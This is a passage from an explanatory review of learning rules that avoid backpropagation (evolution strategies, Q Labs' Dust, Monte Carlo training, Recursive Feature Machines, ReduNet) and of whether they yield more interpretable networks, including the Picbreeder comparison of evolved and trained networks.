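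The update compares each altered copy with the population average. Suppose one alteration raises the loss by 0.3 and another by 0.5. Both copies are worse than the original, but the average rise is 0.4, so the network moves towards the first alteration and away from the second. Cognizant AI Lab's *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026) reports that the original kept improving during long stretches of training in which none of the altered copies outperformed it.

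The same lab had earlier adapted language models with billions of parameters using populations of only 30. These models had already been trained with backpropagation. At that stage, probably only a few kinds of change still matter much, so most weights contribute little noise and the variance is lower than the parameter count would suggest. Training from random weights is harder, and Qin and Huang note that zeroth-order methods have struggled with it.

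EGGROLL, which Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces the computation needed for large populations. A random change to a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix normally needs a million random numbers. EGGROLL uses low-rank changes, the simplest of which fills the matrix by multiplying each number in one list of 1,000 by each number in another. The computer never has to build the altered matrix, but it must still evaluate every member of the population.

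### Perturbing activities instead of weights

Activation perturbation, also called node perturbation, adds noise to the neurons' outputs. The activity arriving through each weight is already available, so the method has to estimate only the receiving neuron's error signal. In the chain, changing the hidden value h gives a slope of −2 with respect to h, and multiplying that by the input of 1 gives the slope for w1.

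This leaves far fewer values to perturb in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights but only 1,000 outputs. The number stays the same in the chain, where each neuron has one incoming weight. *An Educated Guess* (2026) describes a family of methods that ranges from ordinary weight perturbation to something close to node perturbation.

### Dust

In October 2026, the research company Q Labs published a rule that applies this idea to transformers. Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, describe it as the first zeroth-order method to compete with backpropagation at pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from random weights to predict text. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a loss for its prediction at each one. Dust uses these separate losses:

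1. Run the text through the network and record the loss at every token.
2. Add random noise to the outputs of a layer, independently at each token, so that the output y_t at token t becomes y_t + σa_t. Here a_t is a list of normally distributed random numbers and σ sets their strength.
3. Measure how much the loss at each token improved, and turn the improvements into a reward for the noise.
4. Repeat with new noise, and average the noise weighted by its reward. The result estimates the layer's error signal.
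5. Multiply the error signal by the layer's input to get the gradient for its weights, and give this to an ordinary optimizer.

Every token acts as a separate member of the population, so one forward pass tests thousands of perturbations. Q Labs calls this a virtual population.

In a transformer that predicts text from left to right, noise at one token also changes the predictions at later tokens. Dust therefore calculates the reward for that noise by adding up the improvements at its own token and at later ones, with a factor γ that reduces the weight of later ones. For example, if the weight halves with each token (γ = 0.5) and the improvements are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04, the reward is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26. Part of the later improvement is due to the noise added at the later tokens, so a single reward is unreliable and Dust needs many draws of noise.

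机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, explains how Q Labs limits this interference. The program adds noise to different types of layer in separate passes and saves the noise-free results for reuse. For the final layer, it adds noise to the saved outputs and recomputes only the loss.

Inside the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, Dust measures how noise changes the block's output and rewards changes that agree with the error signal it has already estimated there, instead of using the token losses directly. This is the chain rule with a measured change in place of a calculated derivative. Dust therefore uses some of backpropagation's structure, although Q Labs describes it as brute-force search.

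### How Dust compares with backpropagation

Q Labs trained transformers with 2 million to 243 million parameters on at most 20 million tokens of web text. Commercial language models learn from far more, often trillions. All the results in the next two paragraphs are Q Labs' own.

Dust reached a lower loss with 64 draws of noise than EGGROLL did with a population of 16,384, which is 256 times as many. Dahal and colleagues claim an advantage of 1,000 to 10,000 times for training runs of at least a million tokens, but that figure is an extrapolation, and it compares Dust with a version of EGGROLL adapted for transformers. 机器之心 points out that some of the cases in which Dust appears to beat backpropagation also come from fitted curves rather than completed training runs.

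At most population sizes, the model with 243 million parameters outperformed one about 120 times smaller. It should have done worse if noise simply grew with the number of parameters. Dahal and colleagues suggest that a larger network has a search space with better geometry. This is consistent with the variance formula, since extra weights do little harm if their slopes are small, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the reason.

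There is little independent evidence. 机器之心 reports that SOTAAZ Lab reproduced the main comparison between Dust and backpropagation, in which both methods pass through the data once and use plain gradient descent. SOTAAZ found only a small difference between them, not the clear advantage for Dust that Q Labs emphasises. Backpropagation was clearly better and used far less compute when it had a more suitable optimizer or could reuse the data.

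Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) sets up a public contest to train a 37.7-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens without backpropagation. In Q Labs' own results, Dust matches backpropagation when both use plain gradient descent, which usually trains transformers poorly. With better optimizers, Dust does worse than backpropagation, with a loss of 4.167 compared with 3.769 (perplexities of about 65 and 43).

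Dust also requires a lot of computation. Backpropagation takes roughly as much computation per step as three forward passes. If each draw of noise required a full forward pass, 64 draws would take about 20 times as much computation as backpropagation, although saving intermediate results reduces the work for some draws. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement with backpropagation takes substantially more computation, and 机器之心 quotes them as saying that Dust's computation must fall by several orders of magnitude before it could replace backpropagation.

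Within ten days, contest participants cut the time to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds. In a separate track without a time limit, the best entry reached a loss of 3.676, lower than backpropagation with Adam achieved. Q Labs says that backpropagation still does better when it uses the same optimizer as that entry, and that most of the records are tuned to this one small setting.

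The participants' methods matter for interpretability. Much of the improvement came from replacing random noise with a Hadamard cycle, a complete set of mutually perpendicular directions made up of 1s and −1s. The smallest such set is (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two measurements were enough to find the chain's gradient exactly. Another entry measured the error signal once at the top of the network and passed it down to every block, much as direct feedback alignment does but without random weights. The best replacements for backpropagation in this contest therefore either measure its error signal more completely or pass that signal directly to each block.

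### Rebuilding backpropagation from noise

*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) instead uses noise to infer a network's weights from fluctuations in its activity. The neurons output 0 or 1 and would never fire without the noise. If the hidden value in the chain varied at random, the output would vary by twice as much. Dividing the covariance of the two values by the variance of the hidden value would then give 2, which is w2.

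A network can estimate all its forward weights in this way, without reading them directly, and use the estimates to send the output error backwards. This solves the weight transport problem while keeping backpropagation's calculation. The method was tested on very small problems. On simple regression tasks, its updates agreed closely with those of backpropagation. On part of the MNIST digits, networks with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy.

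### Monte Carlo training

*Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) uses an even simpler procedure that doesn't estimate the gradient. It changes one randomly chosen weight by a small random amount and undoes the change if the loss rises. It doesn't take into account how much a change lowers the loss.

This can lead to a different solution. In the chain, both weights need to grow, and changes to each are equally likely to be accepted, so on average they grow at the same rate. They would end near w1 = 0.85 and w2 = 2.35. Gradient descent moves w1 faster at first, so it ends near 0.93 and 2.15.

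On MNIST, a five-layer network reached 98.30% accuracy, compared with 98.19% for backpropagation when both used the whole training set at every step. Training took about 2.5 hours, compared with 23 minutes for backpropagation. A 21-layer network reached 96.95%. Across 5 million attempted changes, each weight in the five-layer network changed fewer than three times on average, and most weights in the 21-layer network must never have changed. Zhao also trained a simple transformer on digits and on a small collection of Shakespeare's text to demonstrate that the procedure works on transformers.

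Most of these networks' weights therefore stay close to their random starting values. Because accuracy depends so heavily on those values, it isn't obvious that this kind of training would produce interpretable neurons. A variant that deletes weights gives a result more relevant to interpretability.

### Could perturbation produce more readable networks?

Dahal and colleagues report that Dust's estimates align better with backpropagation's gradient as the population grows, and that the alignment holds at every scale they tested, up to a billion tokens. More computation should therefore make a network trained with Dust more like one trained with backpropagation, so there is less reason to expect it to be easier to interpret.

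On interpretability, Q Labs argues that researchers have found a model's reasoning in its activations, so perturbing them turns training into "a search over latent reasoning". But Dust's noise points in random directions, which usually don't correspond to any nameable concept, and backpropagation also calculates an error signal for every activation. Neither fact shows what the neurons will represent after training.

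Perturbation could still lead to a different kind of network in two ways. First, large perturbations favour flatter solutions, where small errors in the weights do little harm. If we add independent noise of size σ to both weights of the chain, the average loss at any perfect solution is about ½σ²(w1² + w2²). The sum in brackets is 16.25 for the solution (0.5, 4), about 5.5 for the one that gradient descent finds, and 4 when both weights are 1.41. Evolution strategies minimise the average loss of noisy copies, so they would slowly drift towards the solution with equal weights.

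This preference does not favor readable neurons, since a hidden neuron that holds 1.41 times the input is no easier to describe than one that holds 0.93 times the input. Noise in the activities may make the computation harder to follow, because a network can reduce the effect of the noise by spreading a signal over many neurons. If ten neurons each carry a copy of the signal and the next layer averages them, independent noise contributes only a tenth as much variance as it would with one neuron. An observer would then have to trace ten neurons instead of one to explain the same computation. No study appears to have measured whether networks trained with evolution strategies have more interpretable neurons than comparable ones trained with backpropagation.

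Perturbation methods could also make networks easier to interpret by allowing parts that backpropagation cannot train directly. They need only the value of the loss, not its gradient, so a designer could build a network from yes-or-no rules, lookup tables or calls to an external program, which may be easier to read than layers of continuous numbers. Any benefit would then come from the architecture, which the learning rule makes possible.

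So far, most of the evidence concerns weights limited to a few whole-number values, which save memory. Cognizant AI Lab's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes how to adapt language models with such weights without backpropagation, and reports large improvements in reasoning accuracy. But a billion weights are no easier to understand when they are whole numbers. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* explains that backpropagation can also train these weights, using an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding. The approximation is biased but often works well, so discrete parts don't always require perturbation.

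Zhao's deletion experiments come closer to a readable network. In one version, the only permitted change is to set a weight to zero, yet the network fits all its training images. Another version, which mixes deletions with ordinary random changes, reduced a five-layer network from 334,336 weights to about 1,097 while keeping its accuracy above 95.5%. A person could trace every path from a pixel to an answer in such a network, which would be impractical in the original. Zhao's maps of the surviving input weights show that they lie mainly where the digits appear, and that most connections to the empty background are gone. The maps show which pixels the network uses but not what it computes from them. Researchers can also delete weights from networks trained with backpropagation.

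## Evolved and trained networks that draw the same image

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks with almost identical outputs, so neither is likely to look simpler just because it has learned less. In each pair, one network evolved through people's choices on a website called Picbreeder, and the other learned to reproduce the same picture by gradient descent. The two looked very different inside.

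### Matching the architectures

Each network draws a single image, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, plus a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The neurons use a mixture of functions, including sine waves and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which make repetition and symmetry easy to produce. For example, a Gaussian neuron that receives only x has the same activity at x and −x, so the left half of its pattern mirrors the right.

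Visitors to Picbreeder saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more as parents. The NEAT algorithm then produced the next generation by changing weights at random and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish an image for others to develop further. They didn't have to aim for a particular picture, so someone who started with an egg could end up with a teapot. Evolution strategies, by contrast, estimate the gradient of a fixed loss.

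An evolved network is an irregular graph in which connections can skip several layers. Kumar and colleagues converted each one into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation, by sorting the neurons into layers and adding extra neurons that copy a value forward until a later layer needs it. The result was the smallest layered network that could hold the whole calculation.

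They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the image. The two networks in a pair therefore have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each layer and the same functions, but their wiring differs. The evolved network has a weight of zero wherever evolution never made a connection, while the trained network can use every connection between neighbouring layers. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradient descent on the original wiring of the skull network, but none of the three attempts reproduced the skull.

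### Viewing neurons and varying weights

The first test displays each hidden neuron's activity at every pixel as an image. This shows everything the neuron does, because the pixels are the network's only inputs. Kumar and colleagues examined three pairs in this way:

| Image | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Symmetry appears early, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth | Irregular patches in all 12 layers before the output, where symmetry first appears |
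| Butterfly | Symmetry appears early, and the network specifies each feature once | Separate patterns for the left and right wings |
| Apple | Stem, body and background are separate at first and combine later | Stem, body and background are mixed together |

Only 24 of the neuron images in the evolved skull network are distinct, and the rest are copies from earlier layers. A person could look through all 24 in a few minutes.

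The second test changes one weight at a time and redraws the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight mostly distorts the picture. Where a weight has a recognisable effect, such as changing the size of the apple, it also changes the stem.

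Kumar and colleagues say that the evolved networks have, or come close to, a *unified factored representation*. "Unified" means that the network represents each regularity once and reuses it, and "factored" means that it keeps independent features separate. In a *fractured entangled representation*, the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that networks trained towards a specific objective, typically with backpropagation and gradient descent, tend to develop fractured entangled representations.

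A one-dimensional image whose brightness at position x is |x| shows what fracture means. One network could calculate |x| with a single neuron. Another could use two ReLU neurons, one active only on the right and the other only on the left, and add them together. If we raise one output weight from 1 to 1.5, the two networks no longer draw the same image:

| Network | Brightness at x = −1 | Brightness at x = 1 |
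|---|---|---|
| Either network, before the change | 1 | 1 |
| One shared neuron, after | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One neuron for each side, after | 1 | 1.5 |

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent when we only observe their outputs but behave differently when we intervene on them. Entanglement makes neurons hard to name, but a network that is only fractured can be readable, as in this example, where "the left half" and "the right half" describe the neurons well.

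The trained network could have tidy features along directions that don't line up with single neurons, which would make it look more disordered than it is. Kumar and colleagues checked this by displaying the principal components of each layer's activity, which looked only slightly more organised. They also varied groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which directions the neurons represent. The evolved network still produced recognisable variations, while the trained one still produced distortions. Networks that used only ReLU neurons were also disorganised after training.

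These results bear directly on Lillicrap and Kording's doubt, because they show that two networks can produce the same output while being organised very differently inside. The evolved networks are also the reverse of infomorphic networks, in that many of the evolved neurons are easy to name even though nobody gave them a goal.

### What else differed

The comparison does not isolate the effect of backpropagation, because evolution and training also differed in their targets, the paths they took, how the network grew and the role people played. Kumar and colleagues accordingly refer to "conventional SGD", meaning gradient descent on a fixed architecture with a single target. They expect other methods that pursue a fixed objective to have the same problem.

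An older experiment supports them. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm but set Picbreeder images as explicit targets, with nobody guiding the search. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. Together, the two studies fill three of the four cells in a simple comparison:

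| Method | Fixed target image | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with NEAT | Larger networks, which may be fractured | Unified and factored networks |
| Gradient descent | Fractured and entangled networks | No established method |

The first row suggests that the fixed target matters. However, network size is only indirect evidence of how a network is organised, and removing the target also introduced human choices. An experiment to fill the empty cell would test whether gradient descent can produce unified networks without a fixed target.

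Kumar and colleagues favor the explanation that the two networks differ because they reached the image by different paths. Among the evolved skull's ancestors, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, before anything looked like a face, and later mutations built on it. The other network was trained directly on the finished skull and never had to learn symmetry first. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by training a network on the skull's ancestors in order.

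Human selection complicates the comparison more, because it affects the second test. On Picbreeder, people saw the results of random changes to a network and kept the ones they liked, so a network whose mutations looked interesting was more likely to have descendants. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly explains that Picbreeder favours representations in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. The weight-variation test measures much the same property, so people were in effect selecting networks that would do well on it. The other networks' training did not reward this property.

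*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats the Picbreeder experiment, replacing the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Networks from such a system could help show whether good representations require human taste, but the project aimed to reproduce Picbreeder's conditions, not the quality of its representations.

The wiring also makes symmetry easier for the evolved networks. Suppose a Gaussian neuron receives only x, with a weight of 1. Its activity, 2e^(−x²) − 1, is −0.26 at both x = 1 and x = −1. If the neuron also receives y with a weight of 0.5, then at y = 1 its activity becomes −0.79 at x = 1 and 0.56 at x = −1. A neuron that combines x with other inputs is generally symmetric only if the unwanted weights are exactly zero. Missing connections guarantee this in an evolved network, and any later neuron that receives only symmetric inputs will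 be symmetric whatever its weights are. Gradient descent starts with random weights on every connection, and a loss that measures only the picture does not push the unnecessary ones to zero.

Some of the symmetry in both tests may therefore come from missing connections. They probably don't explain all of it, because varying weights in random directions should also activate some of those connections, and the evolved network's picture still changed in an orderly way.

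### Three chosen images

Kumar and colleagues show only three of the thousands of evolved networks on Picbreeder, and they judge the organisation of the neurons by eye, without a numerical score. They chose the weight variations in the paper to show both methods in their best light while keeping them representative, and they published the full set so that others can check. They cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues, which found that factored representations were common on Picbreeder, so the three networks are probably not rare exceptions.

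The choice of images may be a bigger problem. Every target was a picture that an evolved network had already drawn with a compact calculation, so only gradient descent had to copy a given image. We don't know whether Picbreeder's method could produce a network that draws an arbitrary photograph, let alone an equally tidy one.

### Gradient descent with different wiring

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of wiring by keeping the evolved network's connections, resetting their weights to random values and training them with gradient descent. Many hidden neurons became symmetric, although the result depended on the training settings and never matched the original network. This is more encouraging than the three failed attempts by Kumar and colleagues, and it suggests that backpropagation can find at least part of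 the tidy structure when the architecture makes it easier to reach.

Do and colleagues also started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely resembled another neuron's, retraining after each round. In one case, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the pattern of connections mattered as well as their number. Depth also mattered, with the score for each image peaking at a particular number of layers.

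That score is the share of non-zero weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. Standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three Picbreeder images, while removing similar neurons gave scores of at least 0.05, which rose with better optimizers. A numerical score is better than judging by eye, but this one counts a weight that opens the skull's mouth the same as a weight that does nothing, because changing either leaves a recognisable skull.

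The theory Do and colleagues offer for these results is less convincing. According to the theory, almost every solution at the ideal width and depth is well organised, but in their own table the predicted share of well-organised solutions is 0.26% for a target with three parts, and lower still for more complex targets.

### Gradient descent with a different objective

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the layered butterfly architecture and changed the objective. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also wrote the 2025 paper. They add a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer. In one version, it tries to compress each hidden neuron's image to two numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network minimises

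total loss = picture error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. A neuron with a simple, regular pattern is easier to reconstruct, so the main network can lower its total loss by making its neurons more regular. The second network learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns instead of discouraging them.

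Ordinary training again gave irregular neurons. With the added term, more neurons were symmetric and some showed prominent features of the butterfly. Another version, which compresses the activity of a whole layer at each pixel, produced many neurons that emphasise the butterfly's main shape. All these networks were trained with backpropagation, so it does not always produce disorganised neurons.

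The improvement was not reliable across random starting weights, and the networks that Sheppard and colleagues show are successful examples. Both drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did, so their outputs no longer match its output quite as well. The added term directly rewards regular neuron images, so finding such images is weak evidence of a deeper change. Varying the weights would be a more independent test, but the butterfly results are based on the neuron images.

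Sheppard and colleagues also tested the idea on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. Applying the added term to its attention weights cut the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems from 98,000 to 8,000. Regular internal patterns seem to help this network generalise, but the experiment did not test whether they make it easier for people to understand.

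### From pictures to large models

Kumar and colleagues use the small networks as an analogy for language models, and suggest that fractured circuitry may cause polysemantic neurons and superposition. The three picture pairs do not show this, and a shortage of neurons could also explain superposition. Sheppard and colleagues are more cautious and say they are not claiming that polysemantic neurons go together with fractured representations.

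Some of the evidence from larger models is behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. It may have had separate procedures for different objects, or one unreliable procedure. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but by Kumar and colleagues' own argument, correct answers cannot show that the underlying procedure is unified.

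Studies that look inside models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work which found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules instead of a few general ones. They also cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with collections of heuristics. By contrast, Sheppard and colleagues point to studies that found simple, regular structures in language models' activity for days of the week, colours and counting. Large models may well contain both kinds of representation, with better organisation where training data are plentiful.

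Training a network to draw one skull also puts little pressure on it to represent symmetry as a general property of skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single network on two skulls, then four, and eventually very many, to see whether it begins to use one representation of symmetry for all of them. Do and colleagues tried a small version of this with a skull, a butterfly and an apple in one network. After the same pruning that had helped with single images, the readable features disappeared. These three images have less in common than a thousand skulls would, so the experiment Kumar and colleagues propose could still turn out differently.

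## Networks whose layers are computed from the data

Two methods use formulas to calculate important parts of a model directly from the training data, without needing backpropagation. Recursive Feature Machines calculate how much each direction in the input matters, and ReduNet calculates every layer of a deep network. An observer therefore knows in advance what these numbers mean, whereas anyone who studies an evolved or trained network has to work out afterwards what its weights do.

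### Recursive Feature Machines

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduced Recursive Feature Machines, and *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2024. The method starts from a kernel machine, which gives each training example a coefficient. To make a prediction, the machine multiplies each coefficient by that example's similarity to the new input and adds the results. Similarity falls as the distance between the example and the input grows. On modest datasets, a computer can find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. But an ordinary kernel machine cannot learn to ignore an irrelevant input variable, because its measure of similarity is fixed in advance.

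A Recursive Feature Machine learns the measure of similarity as well:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the training data.
2. At each training example, calculate how steeply the prediction changes as each input changes. This list of slopes is the gradient of the prediction.
3. Turn each gradient into a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the slope for input i times the slope for input j. The average of these matrices is the average gradient outer product, M.
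4. Redefine the squared distance between two inputs x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), so that differences in important directions count for more.
5. Repeat from the first step, usually no more than ten times, and keep the version that predicts validation data best.

These gradients measure how the output changes with the inputs, whereas backpropagation computes how the loss changes with the weights.

Suppose there are two inputs and the function to learn is f(x) = 3x1. Its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so the matrix is

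| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 9 | 0 |
| **x2** | 0 | 0 |

The only nonzero entry is the 9 for x1, so only x1 matters. The new squared distance is 9(x1 − z1)², which is zero for two examples that differ only in x2. In practice, the first fit is imperfect and gives x2 a small entry too, so the method repeats the steps.

The matrix can also show that a combination of inputs matters. For f(x) = 3x1 + 3x2, all four entries are 9, and the matrix has one important direction, (1, 1). But the matrix doesn't show what the model does with an input. For example, 3|x1| has a slope of 3 when x1 is positive and −3 when it is negative. Both slopes square to 9, so 3|x1| has the same matrix as 3x1.

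### The same matrix in trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed this method by studying networks trained with backpropagation. If W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW summarises how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. They propose that in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product of the network's output with respect to the layer's input.

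In four tasks classifying photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97 for the first layer. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. To reduce the influence of the random starting weights in these tests, the researchers started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before the comparison. Their proofs cover only simplified cases, such as training on a single example with a first layer that starts at zero. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) later proved a related alignment in specific high-dimensional settings.

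The matrix can reveal what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its matrix highlighted the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. These tests are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking picture because they measured the effect of changing the photographs.

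However, that network was trained with backpropagation. Researchers can calculate the matrix for any model whose output has gradients, so it is useful whether or not they replace the learning rule. Recursive Feature Machines also find patterns very similar to those ordinary networks find. In 12 face tasks, the most important direction in the machine's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the most important direction in the network's first layer.

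The matrix WᵀW also cannot be used to determine whether individual neurons are monosemantic. A rotation of the weights can turn two neurons that each respond to one feature into two that each respond to both, and it leaves WᵀW unchanged, just as it leaves the energy in predictive coding unchanged.

### Results on tabular data

Recursive Feature Machines work best on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a named quantity. The names also make the matrix easy to read, since a large entry for "age" means more to a person than a large entry for one pixel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report these average accuracies across 121 classification datasets:

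| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine | 85.37% |
| Kernel machine with fixed similarity | 83.76% |
| Random forest (a collection of decision trees) | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The Recursive Feature Machine beat the neural network by 6 points, but only 1.6 of those points came from learning the similarity measure. The rest came from using a kernel machine. Training the Recursive Feature Machine on all the datasets took 40 minutes, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks.

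Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested xRFM, an improved version of the recursive feature machine, against 31 other methods, including recent neural networks and boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for tabular data. On the TALENT benchmark, xRFM performed best overall across 100 datasets with numerical targets and ranked third across 200 classification datasets.

The improved version can also learn different features for different parts of the data. It fits a quick model to a sample, finds the most important direction in that model's matrix, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It keeps splitting until each part has at most about 60,000 examples, then fits a separate Recursive Feature Machine to each.

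Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function that depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. The original method identifies all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM first splits the data on x0, then identifies the three relevant inputs for each half.

On real data, one part of a model that predicts taxi tips relied more on the pickup location than another part did. For house prices in California, the most important input was longitude. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that this is because homes near the coast cost more, but that explanation draws on outside knowledge of California, since the size of the entry shows only that predicted prices change with longitude. They leave a comparison with established measures of feature importance to future work. One such measure, Shapley values, divides a prediction among the inputs.

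### A limit of one matrix for all the data

A single matrix can be correct but uninformative. Suppose the answer is 3x1 for half of the examples and 3x2 for the other half. The average matrix has 4.5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so it weights the two inputs equally. It doesn't show that each example depends on only one input, and using it to measure distance doesn't help the kernel machine.

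*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on data made up of clusters. It names the Recursive Feature Machine, which co-author Mikhail Belkin helped to develop, as a prominent example of a method that learns one global set of important directions. The paper compares the Recursive Feature Machine with ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, which received no cluster labels.

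The first experiment by Abedsoltan and colleagues used 25 clusters and 60 inputs. The first 25 inputs indicated which cluster an example belonged to, the next 25 each determined the answer in one cluster, and the last ten were irrelevant. They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the two inputs that belonged to one cluster. They then measured what share of the neuron's squared activity came from that cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would have a share of 4%.

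The table shows the results for four kinds of neuron. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two weighted sums, so one sum can switch the other on or off. The last column is the product of the other two columns.

| Type of neuron | Specialised, among active neurons | Mostly active on their own cluster, among specialised neurons | Both, among active neurons |
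|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | about 10% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | about 36% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | about 42% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | about 41% |

Randomly rotating the weights left almost no specialised neurons, so chance doesn't explain these results. In another experiment, three directions determined the answer in each of 50 clusters, and 95% of the active ReGLU neurons were specialised. All the specialised neurons were mostly active on their own cluster.

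These networks learned by ordinary gradient descent, so the results are direct evidence that backpropagation does not prevent monosemantic neurons. In the first experiment, changing the type of neuron but not the learning rule quadrupled the share of monosemantic neurons. However, the data were artificial, with well-separated clusters, and the networks had thousands of neurons for at most 50 clusters, so there was little pressure toward superposition. A cluster is also much simpler than a concept such as "dog".

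Specialisation helped the networks learn from fewer examples. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine performed about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, it lost most of its advantage over a kernel machine with fixed similarity, while the networks stayed ahead of both. Abedsoltan and colleagues then grouped examples by which neurons contributed to a trained network's output, and fitted a Recursive Feature Machine to each group. This worked almost as well as using the true clusters.

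They also prove two theorems. The first is that if the weights start very small, every neuron comes to point along the directions of a single cluster early in training. The proof assumes unlimited data and a specific target function, and it does not guarantee that each neuron responds only to its cluster.

The second theorem concerns how many examples a method needs as the number of clusters K grows. A network's error can approach zero if the number of examples grows as a fixed power of K, such as K⁷. For a Recursive Feature Machine, no fixed power is enough, even if it receives the exact matrix for the target function. The guarantee for networks applies to the one that fits the data best within a limit on the size of its weights, and the theorem does not show that backpropagation would find it.

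Abedsoltan and colleagues did not include xRFM in the comparison. xRFM splits the data, which addresses the same weakness, but only on large datasets. Its usual limit is 60,000 examples per part, so it would not split a dataset of 50,000. It would split their largest training set, of 500,000 examples, into 16 parts, so some parts would have to contain several of the 50 clusters.

### ReduNet and the coding rate

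*ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) derives a classifier with many layers from an objective for its features. Features from different classes should spread out as much as possible, while features from the same class should stay close together.

They measure spread by the coding rate, the approximate number of bits per example needed to record the features to a chosen precision ε:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (n/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

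Here, Z is a matrix with one column of n features for each of m examples, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. The rate is higher when the features spread across more directions. The objective, called rate reduction, is the rate for all the examples minus the average of the rates for each class, weighted by class size.

For example, suppose there are two equally large classes and two features, with ε² = 0.5:

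| Arrangement | Rate for all examples | Average rate within classes | Rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples at (1, 0) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Each class split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| One class at (1, 0), the other at (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |

Chan and colleagues prove that with enough features and high enough precision, the best arrangement puts the classes in subspaces at right angles to one another. Each class spreads over as many dimensions of its subspace as possible. Ordinary training often squeezes a class almost to a single point, which discards the differences between its members.

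### Why each layer is one step

ReduNet starts with the input as its features and improves them by gradient ascent. Each layer takes one small step in the direction that increases the rate reduction fastest. For an example with features z, the step is

z_new ∝ z + η(Ez − Σ_j γ_j π_j C_j z)

where η is the step size, γ_j is the share of examples in class j, and π_j is the probability that this example belongs to class j. The layer then scales the result to length 1. Two kinds of matrix do the work:

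- E, the expansion operator, amplifies directions that few examples use. Adding Ez moves the features into those directions and spreads the whole dataset out.
- C_j, the compression operator for class j, amplifies directions outside that class's subspace. Subtracting C_j z pulls an example back towards its own class.

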